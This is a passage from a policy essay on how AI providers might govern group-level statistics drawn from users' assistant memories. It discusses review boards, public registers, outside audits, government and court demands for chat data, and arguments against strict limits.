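A review board would slow research, and one appointed by the provider might approve whatever the provider wanted. The Census Bureau's 2004 review of sensitive requests lapsed because it lacked authority and defensible criteria. A provider's board would need both, preferably set in law, and some members the company could not dismiss.

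### Letting outsiders check

A public register would list each question that staff or customers asked about a group, with the trait, the size of the areas, the purpose and the recipient, but not necessarily the results. The Census Bureau already keeps this kind of register for its custom tables. The register would not block any request, but staff might hesitate to ask for a table of religion by neighbourhood if journalists could read the request.

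Companies would object that a register reveals their plans to competitors. Publishing entries a few months late would partly solve this. Vague entries are a bigger problem, since "civic attitudes by area" could mean almost anything. The register would also have to record queries automatically, because staff might leave out the ones that matter most.

Auditors could compare the register with the company's internal logs. They could also look for signs that a provider was acting on a table, without seeing any of the provider's data. For example, an auditor might open matching test accounts in two towns and use them to ask the assistant the same questions about an election. Suppose 20% of answers in one town and 25% in the other cited a certain kind of source. About 1,100 answers from each town would give the auditor an 80% chance of detecting that difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false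 alarm. Changes that depend on memories would be harder to find, because the test accounts would first need believable histories.

A university or newspaper can afford such an audit, but inspecting internal logs requires the company's agreement or a legal order. Confidentiality terms could also prevent the auditors from publishing their findings.

Representatives of affected groups could sit on the review board and object before an analysis began. They might see risks that the staff missed, such as a local official's history of harassing a religious minority. A tribe or a trade union could choose its own representative, but the board would have to choose one for users who share only a label. The company could stop inviting these representatives unless the law gave them a right to be heard.

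### Requests from governments

A government can sometimes override all of these arrangements. Authorities have already demanded data about groups of users, though no public document seems to show an authority asking an AI provider for political views or religion by area.

The clearest case is from September 2025, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to answer questions for a study of companion chatbots. *Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (Holyoak, 2025) names the companies as Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI. Holyoak wanted the study to examine the effects on children and teenagers.

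The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) required companies to report monthly figures for each age group, including the number of active users and the minutes they spent. It also asked how common sexually themed conversations were in each group. Companies had to describe every type of summary or inference they generate from chats, which seems to include stored memories. They also had to explain who can open such data, for what purpose, and how they record and audit that access. The order therefore sought both aggregate data and some of the information an outside auditor would need.

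A company can ask the FTC to limit or withdraw such an order. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) writes that the agency does not use the answers for law enforcement, though they can influence later cases. Insurance Journal's *Meta, OpenAI Face FTC Inquiry on Chatbot Impact on Kids* (2025) reports that the FTC can use what it learns to open investigations. Either way, data collected to study a group can affect what an authority does next.

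In June 2026, New York's attorney general also sent OpenAI a subpoena. It covered advertising, user engagement, the handling of health data, and the activity of minors and older people, according to a report from the Chinese news agency Xinhua (Wang, 2026, *即将上市之际 OpenAI再收传票*). Both demands served consumer protection, and they show that an authority can seek figures about a whole age group without naming any user.

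Courts can also order companies to hand over conversations in bulk. In January 2026 a federal judge upheld orders that OpenAI give 20 million ChatGPT logs, stripped of identifying details, to news organisations and others suing it over copyright. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that the court rejected OpenAI's offer to search instead for conversations that involved the plaintiffs. The plaintiffs are private parties, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) notes that a protective order covers the logs. The judges considered the privacy of individual users, but someone reading logs without names can still count how often people discuss debt or faith.

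The *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026*, a bill that two US senators introduced in April 2026, would make some sharing routine. AI companies could volunteer figures on how people use their products, by broad task, state or metropolitan area, and age range. The bill protects any particular person, household or employer from identification but has no equivalent rule for groups, although the broad categories would prevent many harmful tables. It would also exempt the companies' submissions from freedom of information requests, which EPIC used to discover the Arab American tables. The Labor Department would publish a database based on the submissions, without saying which company supplied which figures.

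Providers' own rules are mostly about individual accounts. Under OpenAI's policy (2025), a government request must identify the accounts it concerns, US law enforcement needs a warrant or equivalent to obtain content, and OpenAI normally notifies the user first. A table showing levels of distrust by town identifies no account, so there would be no particular user to notify.

Such a request might not appear in the company's statistics either, because they count requests for user data. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 620 requests for information other than content in the first half of 2026, up from 224 in the previous six months. Requests for content rose from 75 to 146 and emergency requests from 10 to 28.

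Anthropic also requires valid legal process and may reject requests that are too broad. It reported no government requests for user data in the first half of 2025, but it reports US national security demands separately, a year late and only as a range. For 2024 the range was 0 to 99.

An agency may also be able to buy data that it cannot demand. MLex's *ACLU, others support Anthropic's US challenge to security risk label* (2026) describes a brief in which civil liberties groups wrote that US agencies lawfully collect Americans' data in bulk, partly by buying it. The brief supported Anthropic in a dispute over the company's refusal to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, for fear of mass domestic surveillance. That dispute concerned how the government uses Claude, not access to Claude users' memories.

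### One table, three requests

Suppose someone asks a provider what share of residents in each postcode distrust elections. Suppose also that a typical postcode has 3,000 adults, 900 of whom use the assistant, and that 180 of those users (20%) have memories that suggest such distrust. The figure easily passes a minimum of 100 users, and differentially private noise at ε = 1 would usually leave the count between 177 and 183. These protections work the same way for everyone who asks, so they cannot distinguish a public-health researcher from a campaign or a security agency, which the other safeguards can do at least in part.

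| Safeguard | Researcher | Campaign | Security agency with a secret court order |
|---|---|---|---|
| No political notes in memory | Guesses from chats and other notes | The same | The same |
| Sealed computation | One approved result | No approved question | Depends on whether the order can force a change in the software |
| Ban on politics by small area | No postcode figures | No postcode figures | Holds only if the law puts it above the order |
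| Separate teams | Statistical team does the work | No access through the sales team | Legal team handles the order |
| Review board | Approves with conditions | Refuses | Can urge the company to fight the order |
| Public register | Lists the project | Lists the refusal | May have no entry |
| Outside audit | Confirms deletion of working files | Looks for access by another route | May not see the order |
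| Representatives | Comment on the plan | Object | May not know |

The researcher suspects that vaccination campaigns fail in some places because people who distrust elections also distrust health advice. She can test this without the map by sending her analysis to the provider, as with a validation server. The provider runs it on the postcode figures inside sealed hardware and returns a single result, which might be that vaccination is 3 percentage points lower for each additional 10 points of distrust. The health service can then use its own records to find places with low vaccination and send clinics there.

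Even with that result, anyone could estimate distrust from published vaccination rates, though only roughly unless the link were very close. The board should also ask the researcher to compare the provider's labels with a survey, since people in one postcode may simply talk to assistants about politics more than people in another.

The campaign might want the map to reassure doubtful voters that officials will count their votes, or to persuade people in its rival's strongholds that voting is pointless. A board would probably refuse the request, and the campaign's opponents could see it in the register. But the campaign could pay a research institute to make the request, or wait for a researcher to publish the map. The ban on tables of politics for small areas is useful because it works even if nobody identifies the real customer.

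The security agency says it expects trouble at polling stations. If it only asks or offers to pay, the provider can refuse, as it could with any other customer. A valid court order overrides company policies, and secrecy can make the register and the audit ineffective. It is less clear whether a court could make a provider create a new table. Laws can also change quickly in an emergency, as the census law did in 1942. The provider's best protection is therefore to keep neither such notes nor the old chats from which they could be reconstructed.

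After seeing the map, the agency might try to identify individuals. Abdalla describes how US investigators recently tried to identify a ChatGPT user from particular prompts. That request was narrow and helped solve a serious child safety case, but an agency that found a postcode where distrust is high could use the same method to demand the names of everyone there who had questioned the election. If it has evidence that a particular person threatened election workers, it can seek a warrant for that person's account and doesn't need the map.

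### The case against strict limits

Critics of strict limits can point out that nobody has documented harm from pooled assistant memories, while the benefits of good data are well known. Ritchie argues that governments' decisions about data access have often done more to protect the organisation than to help the public. In his view, the academic literature encouraged this by focusing on worst cases with little evidence of how often they occur. He describes an alternative that assumes data will be available if at all possible and treats confidentiality as a constraint.

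The lack of documented harm is weak evidence when outsiders can't see what providers do. Ritchie's alternative also relies on controls that providers now lack, since his researchers have outside approval and work in a setting that someone else supervises. But he is persuasive that an agency should first control people, purposes and settings, and can then leave more detail in the data where those controls are strong. A blanket ban would go too far if it left the vaccination researcher no way to get her result.

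Limits can also conceal inequality. *Inside Commerce efforts to break data siloes and improve integrity* (Robles, 2026) reported on a proposed overhaul of the US census that would drop its questions about race. The census could then no longer show whether one racial group lives in more crowded homes than another. Similarly, a provider that stores nothing about ethnicity can't easily check whether its assistant gives worse medical advice to some ethnic groups.

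That check requires users' ethnicity but not their postcode. A provider could invite several thousand users to state their ethnicity for this check, store the answers separately from their memories and publish national results. Discrimination by a single local hospital would be harder to find in national results, so a review board might reasonably allow finer geographic detail to look for it. Any ban on small-area tables should therefore include an exception for such cases and name the body that decides on them.

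The most serious objection is that restricting publication can leave the knowledge inside the company. A provider allowed to calculate loneliness by town but not to publish it could use the figures to sell companionship features, while the town's health service never saw them. Supporters of the Senate bill make a related case for openness. The Business Software Alliance, an industry association quoted by Senator Budd's office (2026), expects shared data to help businesses, researchers and governments understand how people use AI. But a voluntary scheme lets each company decide whether to share anything.

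One safeguard is to apply the same limit to tables the provider uses internally as to tables it publishes. The provider could not make a table for its own use if the table would be too dangerous to publish, and it would have to publish any permitted table it used to make decisions. The provider would lose some commercial advantage and some product research. It would also need exceptions for work such as fraud detection, because publishing those figures could warn the people committing fraud. The review board could decide on the exceptions, and auditors could check that the provider did not describe its marketing as fraud detection.
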